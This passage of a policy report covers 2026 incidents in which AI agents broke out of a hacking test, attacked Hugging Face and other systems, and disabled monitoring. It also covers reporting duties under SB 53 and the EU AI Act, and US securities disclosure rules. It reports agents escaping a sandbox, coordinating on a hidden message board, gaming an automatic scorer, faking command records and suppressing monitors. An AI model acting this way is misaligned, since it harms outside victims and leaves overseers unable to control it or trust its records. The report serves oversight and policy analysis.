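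Under one recommendation, whenever the state ordered a company to shut down a model, Cal OES would have to investigate, identify the lessons and update its safety guidance, much as aviation learns from accidents. A near miss like the example finding would not trigger this duty, because it would apply only after a shutdown order.

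## How the AI agent incidents of 2026 became known

In 2026, AI agents from several developers entered computer systems without permission, mostly during the developers' tests. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act already required developers to report some incidents, but most of what the public learned came from a victim, the developers' own announcements or a lawsuit.

### The known incidents

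The best documented case is from July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. That month the agents also took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In May, agents in an unrelated training run had used Hugging Face access tokens (which work like passwords) that users had left exposed online.

OpenAI's models also obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, according to a lawsuit California later filed, summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The target was the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests going back to April. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites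 over the summer.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer learned | Who else heard, and when | Who made it public | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face, 20 July; European Commission, before OpenAI's statement | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI, 21 July | 5 to the victim's announcement, 10 to OpenAI's |
| OpenAI's agents use exposed Hugging Face tokens | 26 May | — | — | OpenAI, in detail on 26 August | 92 |
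| OpenAI's agents take over part of its own infrastructure | 19 July | 19 July | — | OpenAI, 5 August | 17 |
| OpenAI's agents and the Medicare portal | June | — | Australian government, 10 September | — | 72–101 until the government heard |
| OpenAI's agents probe US government websites | Summer | — | — | OpenAI, by 25 September | — |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | — | European Commission, before the public | Anthropic, 30 July | 91–120 for an April breach |

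Delays run from the start of the event, and a dash marks a date or figure that the accounts cited here do not supply.

Anthropic disclosed a further breach in September. Other incidents involved a German-language wiki, and models from Meta and Google that the outside security company Irregular was testing. Meta has acknowledged that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

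The Hugging Face attack became public unusually fast because the victim noticed it. The other delays in the table range from 17 days to about four months. These delays don't prove that a company withheld what it knew, because a developer may find an old incident only when it searches its logs for something else.

### How the Hugging Face attack came out

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, in an environment that was supposed to have no direct internet access. They got out, and between 11 and 13 July they entered parts of Hugging Face's live systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July.

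OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer the next day to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's research infrastructure. The following day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and its investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

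In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned what its agents had done. The company stopped the test and made a public statement on 21 July.

OpenAI's (2026) claim in that statement that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally" is only partly right. The alert of 19 July concerned the agents' takeover of OpenAI's infrastructure, which the later technical report treats as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's staff found the stolen credentials themselves, but they might have taken much longer to learn how the agents had used them if Hugging Face had not investigated. Reuters reported that OpenAI noticed the attack only well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew of it (carried in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG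 Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026).

OpenAI revised its account as it learned more. It first described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release", but a week later said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. The difference matters in Europe because research models are the ones the AI Act is least certain to cover. In the same update, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. It said it was notifying the owners of those services.

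OpenAI's staff described the attack in more detail at Black Hat, a security conference, on 5 August. The company published its 37-page technical report on 26 August.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The technical report shows that OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble well before July. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board on which agents left each other notes, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to the hacking test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.

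On 5 July, after an internal server crashed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, tightened some controls and told the maker of its software about the flaw the agents had exploited. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access the next day.

OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. It had also deliberately switched off some safeguards so that the test could measure the models' full abilities. When it later ran the review system from its commercial products on records of the attack, the system flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions.

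Critics blame OpenAI more directly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the technical report as evidence that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and attributes it to a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company for a problem every major lab has found.

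The evidence supports the critics' claims about detection more than their claims about disclosure. Once OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. Most of the delay came earlier, in the 55 days between the first internal sighting and that discovery. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery does little to shorten such delays. It might do more if the law counted what junior staff knew, but SB 53 does not define discovery or specify whose knowledge triggers the deadline.

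### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the attack at its offices, and they published a 91-page report on the same day as OpenAI's own (Fortune, 2026). The terms they describe show how much an outside evaluator's access depends on what the company agrees to.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) addresses seven questions agreed with OpenAI on 29 July. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. They covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

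The researchers were due to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, after they raised questions about the data and pointed out what was missing. They started with about 285 records of individual agents, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion, and ended with about 1,300. They could interview staff and ask for more data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using that model.

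OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. It let the researchers quote at most 30 excerpts from the agents' private reasoning, although their confidential report to the company contained more than 100. The researchers changed some of the tone and emphasis after OpenAI commented. They say they knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, but they stand by their conclusions. In their opening statement, they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions apart from the removals noted in the report.

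The investigation still changed the public account. OpenAI's first statement described the agents as trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the period reviewed, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many also researched how to falsify or delete the records of their own actions.

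The biggest gap concerns OpenAI's own conduct. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, internal investigation and plans to prevent another attack, as well as the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and were not asked to check it. The public therefore has an outside account of what the agents did, but must rely largely on OpenAI to learn when its staff knew about it.

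According to The Decoder, METR had called for more than this, proposing full investigations that would trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

### Whether SB 53 required a report

None of the accounts of these incidents mentions a death or an injury, so most of the incidents fall outside SB 53. Under that law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that enters a government health portal and takes private data has not caused bodily injury, and neither did Anthropic's breaches or the probing of a US government website.

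The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, one of the kinds of event in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. But the definition also requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and nothing suggests that the attack came close to either.

Deception is the only category that might apply. SB 53 excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it, but ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so OpenAI could not easily claim that exclusion. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 7% of the agent records they evaluated contained faked commands, meaning that the agent had run something other than what the record showed. California could argue that agents able to attack another company and falsify their own records demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

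The case for reporting seems strong enough that a cautious company would have filed. OpenAI knew of the faking by 26 August at the latest, when METR published its findings, so a report would have been due no later than 10 September. OpenAI could argue, and a court might accept, that the faked commands were small, easily spotted experiments and that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer rather than the people supervising them.

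This assumes that the research model exceeds SB 53's computing threshold. It probably does, since OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack.

SB 53 places the duty to report on the developer, so Meta or Google would have to report a qualifying incident even if an outside tester such as Irregular was running the test. Another problem is that Irregular would have no duty to tell the state, and the developer's 15 days to report would start only when the developer discovered the incident.

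#### A real case close to the example finding

In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The case closely resembles that of the hypothetical model that switched off its monitor.

As in the hypothetical case, whether OpenAI owed California a report would depend on whether the agents deceived the company in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The public heard about the problem because OpenAI disclosed it.

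### Whether the EU's rules required a report

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also fits these events poorly. Hugging Face could perhaps claim serious harm to property, if damaging computer systems and copying private code count. The Medicare case involved sensitive data, but the Act's fundamental rights category covers breaches of EU law, which would not usually protect Australian patients.

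The Code of Practice fits better. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. The agents gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems, which is serious by ordinary standards. OpenAI learned of its model's involvement on 20 July, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. Anthropic's three breaches might also qualify, depending on how much access its models gained. Meta did not sign the Code and would only have to report a serious incident "without undue delay".

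All of this depends on whether the Act covers models being tested, which lawyers dispute. The argument for coverage is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the research prototype, because OpenAI offers Sol to customers.

### What the companies are known to have filed

The table separates what the rules seem to require from what the companies are known to have reported. SB 53 exempts incident reports from disclosure under public records requests, so a company may have filed a report in California even if no filing is publicly known.

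| Incident | SB 53 | AI Act and Code | Known reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Arguable, as deception | Probably, if the Act covers the test | OpenAI told the Commission early |
| OpenAI's own infrastructure | Probably not: no injury | Possibly, as a cybersecurity breach | None known |
| Medicare portal | Probably not: no injury | Uncertain | Australian government told; no regulatory filing known |
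| US government websites | Probably not: no injury | Probably not, if the agents only probed them | None known |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Probably not: no injury | Possibly, as cybersecurity breaches | Anthropic told the Commission early |
| Internal agents able to disable monitoring | Depends on deception and risk | Probably not | OpenAI published it; no filing known |

European officials have confirmed that both companies alerted the Commission to the first incidents early and have filed incident reports, which remain confidential. The Commission learned of some other cases from the press. OpenAI's early notice would have come well within the five-day limit, since the company went public one day after making the connection. It is less clear whether the Commission treated that notice as a formal first report.

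New York's and Illinois's laws would not have changed the results much, because they copy California's definitions. The FRONTIER Act would have, because it covers a loss of control even if nobody gets hurt.

### How California learned of more than 80 cases

Soon after the Hugging Face attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, and Alabama opened an investigation in August. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, says OpenAI had "released" the experimental model, although OpenAI says it never intended to release it. Officials who rely on second-hand accounts can easily get such facts wrong.

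In October, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta includes the Hugging Face attack in that total. According to NPR, the state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. OpenAI counted these cases itself, and some may have been minor. IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

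According to the state's complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages, and refused to provide details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and points to the technical and independent reports it has published. No court has ruled on the dispute.

Bonta sued for unfair competition and public nuisance, and seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but a claim under its reporting rule would require the state to prove that at least one of these events was a critical safety incident. The state can sue over misleading statements and unsafe testing using events that SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report.

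### What the known incidents cannot reveal

Agent incidents have usually become public because an outsider noticed them or because the developer looked for them and published what it found. If an agent misbehaves only on its developer's own network, there is no outside victim to report it. An agent that quietly reads someone's account may also go unnoticed. OpenAI found two such accounts during its review of the Hugging Face attack. Its agents had read material in them but had not used them to attack Hugging Face.

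For this reason, the public cases cannot show how often agents escape control, or whether the typical escape is as serious as the Hugging Face attack. They are also a poor basis for comparing companies. OpenAI may have a long list of incidents because it contained its agents badly, ran more dangerous tests, or searched its records more thoroughly once it was under scrutiny. A developer with no known incidents may have safer models or may have searched less thoroughly.

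Even the developer's own records may be incomplete. OpenAI copied the messages on its agents' message board for investigators on 20 July. By the day before, the agents had administrator access to the system that held the board. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered this evidence, but could not rule it out. They were also missing data on a small share of the agents' activity. The developer, the victim and two outside organisations all examined this incident closely. Nobody has published a comparable investigation of the other cases that OpenAI counted.

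## What securities law makes a developer tell investors

Incidents like these can also cost a developer's shareholders money, through lawsuits, lost customers and delayed products. US securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to tell investors about such risks. The main statutes are the Securities Act of 1933, which governs how companies sell shares, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which governs later trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces both acts and writes the detailed rules under them.

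Securities laws protect people as investors. Under these laws, a danger to the public matters only if it could affect the value of the company's shares, for example because victims would sue or a regulator would order a model off the market. If nobody could hold the developer liable for a disaster, investors might have little financial reason to care about it. A dangerous ability can even benefit investors, since a model that finds software flaws better than rival models is easier to sell.

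The SEC's current leaders want to limit disclosure rules to this purpose. PLI's *Chairman Atkins' Speech* quotes the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, complaining in December 2025 that interest groups, politicians and sometimes the SEC itself had "weaponized" the rules for social and political ends. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal its climate disclosure rules because they exceeded its authority, according to GableGotwals' *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals*. A rule that made companies disclose AI dangers for the public's benefit would probably meet the same objection.

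### What counts as material

Most of these duties cover only "material" facts. In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a case about a shareholder vote on a takeover, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a "substantial likelihood" that it would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote. In other words, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of available information, though it need not change anyone's vote. The Court rejected a lower court's standard, which covered any fact a shareholder "might" consider important, because it thought the standard was so low that companies would bury shareholders in trivia.

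The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) applied this definition to buying and selling shares, and to events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger while it was in talks with another company. The Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on how probable it is and how much it would affect the company. It agreed with an earlier judge that merger talks can become material sooner when the merger would mean a small company's "death", even if most talks at that stage fail.

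The Court refused to set a fixed threshold. It suggested judging a merger's probability from evidence such as board resolutions and instructions to bankers. By analogy, a court judging a safety finding might ask whether the finding reached the board and what the directors did about it. Under that test, companies that take internal warnings seriously would benefit only if they also disclosed them. The test would also give managers an incentive to keep alarming conclusions out of the minutes.

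Weak evidence can be material. Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws* describes a 2011 case about Zicam, a cold remedy that some users blamed for their loss of smell. The manufacturer argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court unanimously held that investors might still have found them important, because Zicam was the company's main product. An AI developer likewise could not dismiss a finding as immaterial just because it had seen the behaviour only a few times.

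However, jurors must judge materiality by the circumstances when the company spoke, under the Ninth Circuit's *Securities Misrepresentations or Omissions*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California. Investors could not use a disaster in 2028 to prove that a log entry from 2026 was material.

### A small chance of a very large loss

Lawyers often summarise the *Basic* test as probability times magnitude. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion, and a disaster caused by one of its models would cost its shareholders $500 billion. The expected loss is the chance of the disaster multiplied by $500 billion.

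| Chance of the disaster | Expected loss | Share of the company's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $5 million | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $500 million | 0.05% |
| 1 in 100 | $5 billion | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | $50 billion | 5% |

Accountants often use 5% as a first test of whether an error in a company's accounts matters, although SEC staff have warned them not to rely on it alone. If a court applied that threshold to expected losses, a risk of losing half the company's value would be material only if its probability were at least 1 in 10. But few investors would ignore a 1 in 100 chance of losing half their money, even though the expected loss of 0.5% is no bigger than an ordinary day's fall in the share price. The Court said to balance probability against magnitude, which leaves room to give extra weight to ruinous losses.

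The larger problem is that nobody knows which row is correct. Two honest experts at the same company might put the chance at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, and their estimates of the expected loss would differ by a factor of 1,000. Bankers can compare a merger with thousands of earlier ones, but no such record exists for disasters caused by frontier models, so a developer's lawyers could defend almost any estimate.

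The result also depends on what investors already believe. A finding that puts the chance at 1 in 100 adds $4.5 billion to the expected loss if investors had assumed 1 in 1,000, but nothing if they had already assumed 1 in 100. A company whose executives often warn of catastrophe could therefore argue that one more alarming test result hardly changes the total mix. This argument is somewhat persuasive for general dangers, but much less so for a specific failure in the company's own safeguards, which investors could not have inferred from those warnings.

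Magnitude is limited because shareholders normally cannot lose more than they invested. If the disaster cost the world $20 trillion, this company's shareholders could still lose at most $1 trillion on their shares. The limit keeps a tiny chance of an enormous catastrophe from dominating the calculation, but it also excludes most of the harm that makes such a catastrophe worth preventing.

### What listed companies must report

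The SEC's Regulation S-K sets out what companies must disclose besides their accounts. Item 105 requires them to describe the material factors that make their shares a risky investment. These "risk factors" appear in the document offering the shares and in each annual report, and companies must update them during the year if they change materially. The SEC discourages generic warnings that any company could give, but companies include many anyway because a warning can help them defend against a later lawsuit. In February 2026, Atkins and a senior colleague criticised risk factors as too long and defensive, and suggested that the SEC might standardise the basic ones, according to Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026).

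Item 303 covers management's account of the company's results. Managers must discuss known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. "Reasonably likely" means more than a remote possibility, but not necessarily more likely than not. The rule therefore applies more readily to commercial consequences than to rare disasters. For example, if a developer expected regulators to delay its next model, it might have to discuss the effect on sales.

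Item 106 requires a company to describe each year how it manages cybersecurity risks and how its board oversees them. The company must also explain whether these risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to. The SEC has considered simplifying these descriptions so that they don't "shame" companies into changing their practices, according to Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures*.

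The fastest deadline comes from Form 8-K, which companies use to announce important events between regular reports. Under Item 1.05, a company must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, which it must do "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it. If staff found that someone had stolen a model's weights, and the company decided the following Monday that the theft was material, the report would be due that Friday. It would have to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect, but could leave out technical details that would hinder the response. The US Attorney General can postpone a report that would endanger national security or public safety.

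Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer must report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. A listed developer might therefore have to disclose a theft publicly within days without having to report it to the state.

Item 1.05 fits agents' attacks on outsiders less well, because it covers unauthorised events on or through a company's systems that endanger those systems or the information in them. The attack on Hugging Face mainly endangered systems outside OpenAI. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure fits better, but OpenAI was not a listed company in July 2026, so the rule did not apply to either event.

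Companies may soon file some of these reports less often. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to let companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report, and lawyers expect final rules on several such proposals in early 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). The half-yearly report would still include material changes to risk factors, according to Cahill's *SEC Proposed Rules Would Overhaul Public Company Reporting*. But a company could wait longer to disclose those changes, unless another rule required it to do so sooner.

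### What happens if a company misleads investors

Buyers have their strongest claim when a company first sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, they can sue if the registration statement, the document that describes the company and the offer, contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact it had to include. They do not have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably, but the company cannot.

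Section 12 also lets buyers sue whoever sold them the shares through a misleading prospectus or sales presentation. Buyers can get their money back with interest, less any income from the shares, unless the seller shows that it took reasonable care.

Damages under Section 11 can be far larger than fines under SB 53, which are at most $1 million per violation. If a developer sold $40 billion of shares and the price fell 10% after the truth came out, buyers could claim up to $4 billion, minus any part of the fall that the company could prove had another cause. Section 11 may therefore give a newly listed developer a stronger financial reason to be accurate about safety than any other US law, but only where safety is material to investors.

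Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the 1934 Act, forbids material falsehoods and half-truths in connection with buying or selling shares. It can therefore cover an interview, a blog post or a system card as well as an official filing. Investors who sue must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, that they relied on what it said and that this caused their loss. *Basic* made reliance easier to show by having courts presume, when shares trade on a well-developed market, that investors relied on the price, which reflects the company's public statements. The SEC can enforce the rule without proving reliance or loss.

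Vague assurances carry little legal risk because courts usually treat a statement such as "safety is our highest priority" as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. A claim to monitor every internal model around the clock is a factual statement that someone can test. As with safety frameworks in California, a developer is more likely to be penalized for breaking a specific promise than for making a vague one.

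### Silence and half-truths

A company must disclose a material fact when a specific rule requires it, or when an earlier statement would mislead investors without it. It has no general duty to publish all material facts. If it wants to buy or sell its own shares, it must first disclose the material facts it knows or wait to trade. Stock exchanges also tell listed companies to release important news promptly, but investors generally cannot sue a company for breaking an exchange's rules.

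The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) shows how much this can protect a company that stays silent. Macquarie owned terminals that stored a high-sulphur fuel oil. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency adopted a sulphur limit that threatened demand for the oil, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. When Macquarie announced in 2018 that customers were renting less storage, its share price fell 41%. An investor sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the threat.

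The justices unanimously held that a pure omission does not violate the relevant part of Rule 10b-5, even when another rule required disclosure. An omission violates that part only if it makes something the company said misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them only that he had dessert.

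An AI developer that has never described its monitoring could therefore say nothing about a failed monitor without breaking Rule 10b-5. If it tells investors that a monitor checks every action its agents take, but omits that agents often disable the monitor, it has told a half-truth. Investors must still show that the omitted fact was material, because *Basic* rejected the idea that denying a trivial fact makes it important. After *Macquarie*, companies must still comply with Item 303, which the SEC can enforce, and Section 11 still expressly covers required facts that a company leaves out.

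#### Risks that have already happened

A risk factor can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as something that might happen. In 2018 Google found a software flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, for about three years. Google fixed the flaw but did not announce it. Its parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let the investors' claims over those reports proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

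*In re Facebook* (2023) went further. Facebook had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, although it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook argued that its business had not yet suffered, but the Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because a reader could have concluded that no misuse on that scale had occurred. The Supreme Court heard arguments but dismissed the case in November 2024 without ruling on it. The SEC had already fined Facebook $100 million in 2019 over similar statements.

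Companies object that everyone reads a risk factor as a warning about the future, not as a history. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and neighbouring states, took roughly that view in 2015. A company that had to list every minor occurrence would also produce the avalanche of trivia that the Supreme Court feared in *TSC*. But a company can avoid both problems by adding a sentence that says the risk has materialised and how serious it was. The Ninth Circuit's approach matters most for frontier developers because several have their headquarters in San Francisco. A developer there that has repeatedly lost control of its agents would take a real legal risk by writing only that it "could" lose control of them.

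### Before, during and after a stock market listing

A private company files no annual or quarterly reports with the SEC. Its investors get the information they negotiate for, and large investors may get far more than employees who own a few shares. Rule 10b-5 still applies whenever the company sells shares, including in a private funding round, so a private developer that raises money by lying about its safety record can face the same fraud claims as a listed one.

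To sell shares to the public, a company files a registration statement on Form S-1. It may first submit a draft to the SEC confidentially. Anthropic did this for a proposed offering, and its announcement gave no information about the business, the number of shares or their price. At this stage the law restricts publicity that might stimulate demand for the shares. The company can still normally publish routine factual information for customers, which would probably include a system card in its usual form.

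SEC staff read the draft and send comments, often within about a month. They might ask the company to explain a vague risk factor or give evidence for a claim. The company replies and revises the draft until the staff have no more questions. The company must publish the registration statement and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts pitching the shares to large investors. The SEC later publishes the staff's comments and the company's replies. Outsiders can therefore see how a warning about AI safety changed from one draft to the next, which they can rarely do with a safety framework or a system card.

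The SEC's staff check whether the document discloses what it should. They do not test the company's models or decide whether the shares are a good investment. They also cannot see what the company left out unless something in the draft or in the news prompts them to ask.

Once the SEC declares the registration statement effective and the shares start trading, the requirements for regular reports and Form 8-K apply. The SEC has proposed giving all newly listed companies at least five years before they face its fullest disclosure requirements, according to A&O Shearman. The proposal would mainly relax requirements on executive pay and audits of financial controls, so companies would still have to describe material risks.

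### Telling evaluators and regulators before the public

Regulation FD (Fair Disclosure) bars listed companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. If a company or its senior officials give material non-public information to a covered person, the company must publish it at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish it promptly, normally within 24 hours. Covered persons are mainly brokers, investment advisers, funds, and shareholders who seem likely to trade on the news.

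This list does not include regulators or outside evaluators such as METR. A publicly traded developer can therefore send California an incident report, or let METR study an unreleased model, without publishing the same information. Regulation FD might apply if the evaluator owns the developer's shares, or if a cloud company that has invested in the developer also tests its models. In those cases a written promise of confidentiality is enough, because Regulation FD exempts people who have expressly agreed to keep the information secret.

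An evaluator with confidential access who learns of a serious failure and sells the developer's shares before the public hears of it could be guilty of insider trading. Regulation FD does not make the company responsible when an employee leaks information in breach of a duty to the company, because under the rule that employee is not speaking for the company. Other laws may still apply to the employee.

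### The SEC and false claims about AI

The SEC's AI cases have mostly concerned companies that exaggerated their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. The SEC brought the first cases in March 2024, charging two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, with making false and misleading statements about how they used AI (Fortune, 2024). Delphia claimed that its AI could predict which companies were "about to make it big", according to Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*. Together, the two firms paid $400,000.

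Later cases involved listed companies and individual founders. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, then a listed company, had misled investors about how much human help its drive-through ordering system needed. A few months later the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with raising money by claiming that AI completed purchases that workers were mostly making by hand.

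The SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026 and three in August and September, according to The Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). Two involved supposed trading platforms that the SEC alleged were scams. The third, against GenesisAI, involved a marketplace for AI models and a waiting list of customers that did not exist. None of the cases tested a frontier developer's account of its own safety. They confirm that a false claim about AI can be securities fraud, but they give little guidance on how much a developer must reveal about a dangerous model.

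The SEC has also turned to the industry's economics. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said on 30 October 2026 that the agency was examining AI companies' disclosures, while investors feared a bubble fed by circular deals, Prentice (2026) reported in *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*. In a circular deal, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. Woodcock warned that "enforcement will be present" where disclosures fall short, according to National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026). In *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026), Gesmer Updegrove expects the next cases to concern these financial arrangements more than whether a company really uses AI.

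SEC enforcement as a whole has declined. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 actions in the year to September 2026 and obtained about $1.1 billion, although the agency's leaders say they do not measure success by such totals. Private investors have continued to file AI-related lawsuits at a steady rate, so a developer might reasonably worry more about its shareholders than about the SEC.

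#### Whether AI needs its own disclosure rule

In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted to recommend guidance on AI disclosure. The guidance would ask companies to define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it and report material uses of it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The committee recommended it because it considered current disclosures too inconsistent for investors to compare.

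Atkins rejected the idea at the same meeting, saying that existing rules already require companies to disclose material AI information, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025). He is right that no gap exists in principle, but the table of expected losses shows how easily two companies could in practice reach opposite conclusions about the same danger. The committee's complaint about consistency is strongest in such cases. Its proposal would have helped only a little, because it focused on how companies use and oversee AI and set no test for rare, severe harms.

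### The example finding under securities law

If the company whose internal model switched off its monitor were private, it would not have to report the incident to the SEC. But it could not legally tell investors in a funding round that its monitoring had never failed if that claim mattered to their decision.

If the company were preparing to list its shares, its lawyers would have to compare the finding with the draft registration statement. They would need to reconsider any warning that models "could" disable safeguards, particularly in California. The company might decide that one harmless event was too minor to mention, but that decision would be harder to defend if it also promoted its monitoring in the statement as a reason to buy the shares.

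A listed company would also have to consider whether to report the event on Form 8-K. The event could arguably be a cybersecurity incident, because it took place on the company's own systems and may have endangered their integrity. The four-day deadline would start only if the company decided that the incident was material, which it probably would not, since no customer suffered and no money was lost. For the $1 trillion company, even a finding that doubled the estimated chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 would raise the expected loss by only 0.05% of the company's value.

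That could change if the finding had commercial effects. Suppose the company postponed a major release while it rebuilt the monitor. If much of next year's revenue depended on that release, the delay would probably be material, and Item 303 might require managers to discuss it in their next report. The company could then disclose the delay without revealing that the model had switched off its monitor, unless leaving that out would make its explanation misleading.

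An employee who thought the company had misled investors could report this to the SEC, and federal whistleblower law might protect that report. The employee would have a much weaker reason to contact the SEC if they thought only that the model was dangerous.

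## What AI developers have told investors about safety

Anthropic's registration statement for its stock market listing is an unusually long public account of what can go wrong at an AI lab. The company sent the SEC a confidential draft on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and made the statement public on 26 October. Its shares began trading in November. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reported that the offering was the biggest ever, ahead of SpaceX's earlier that year.

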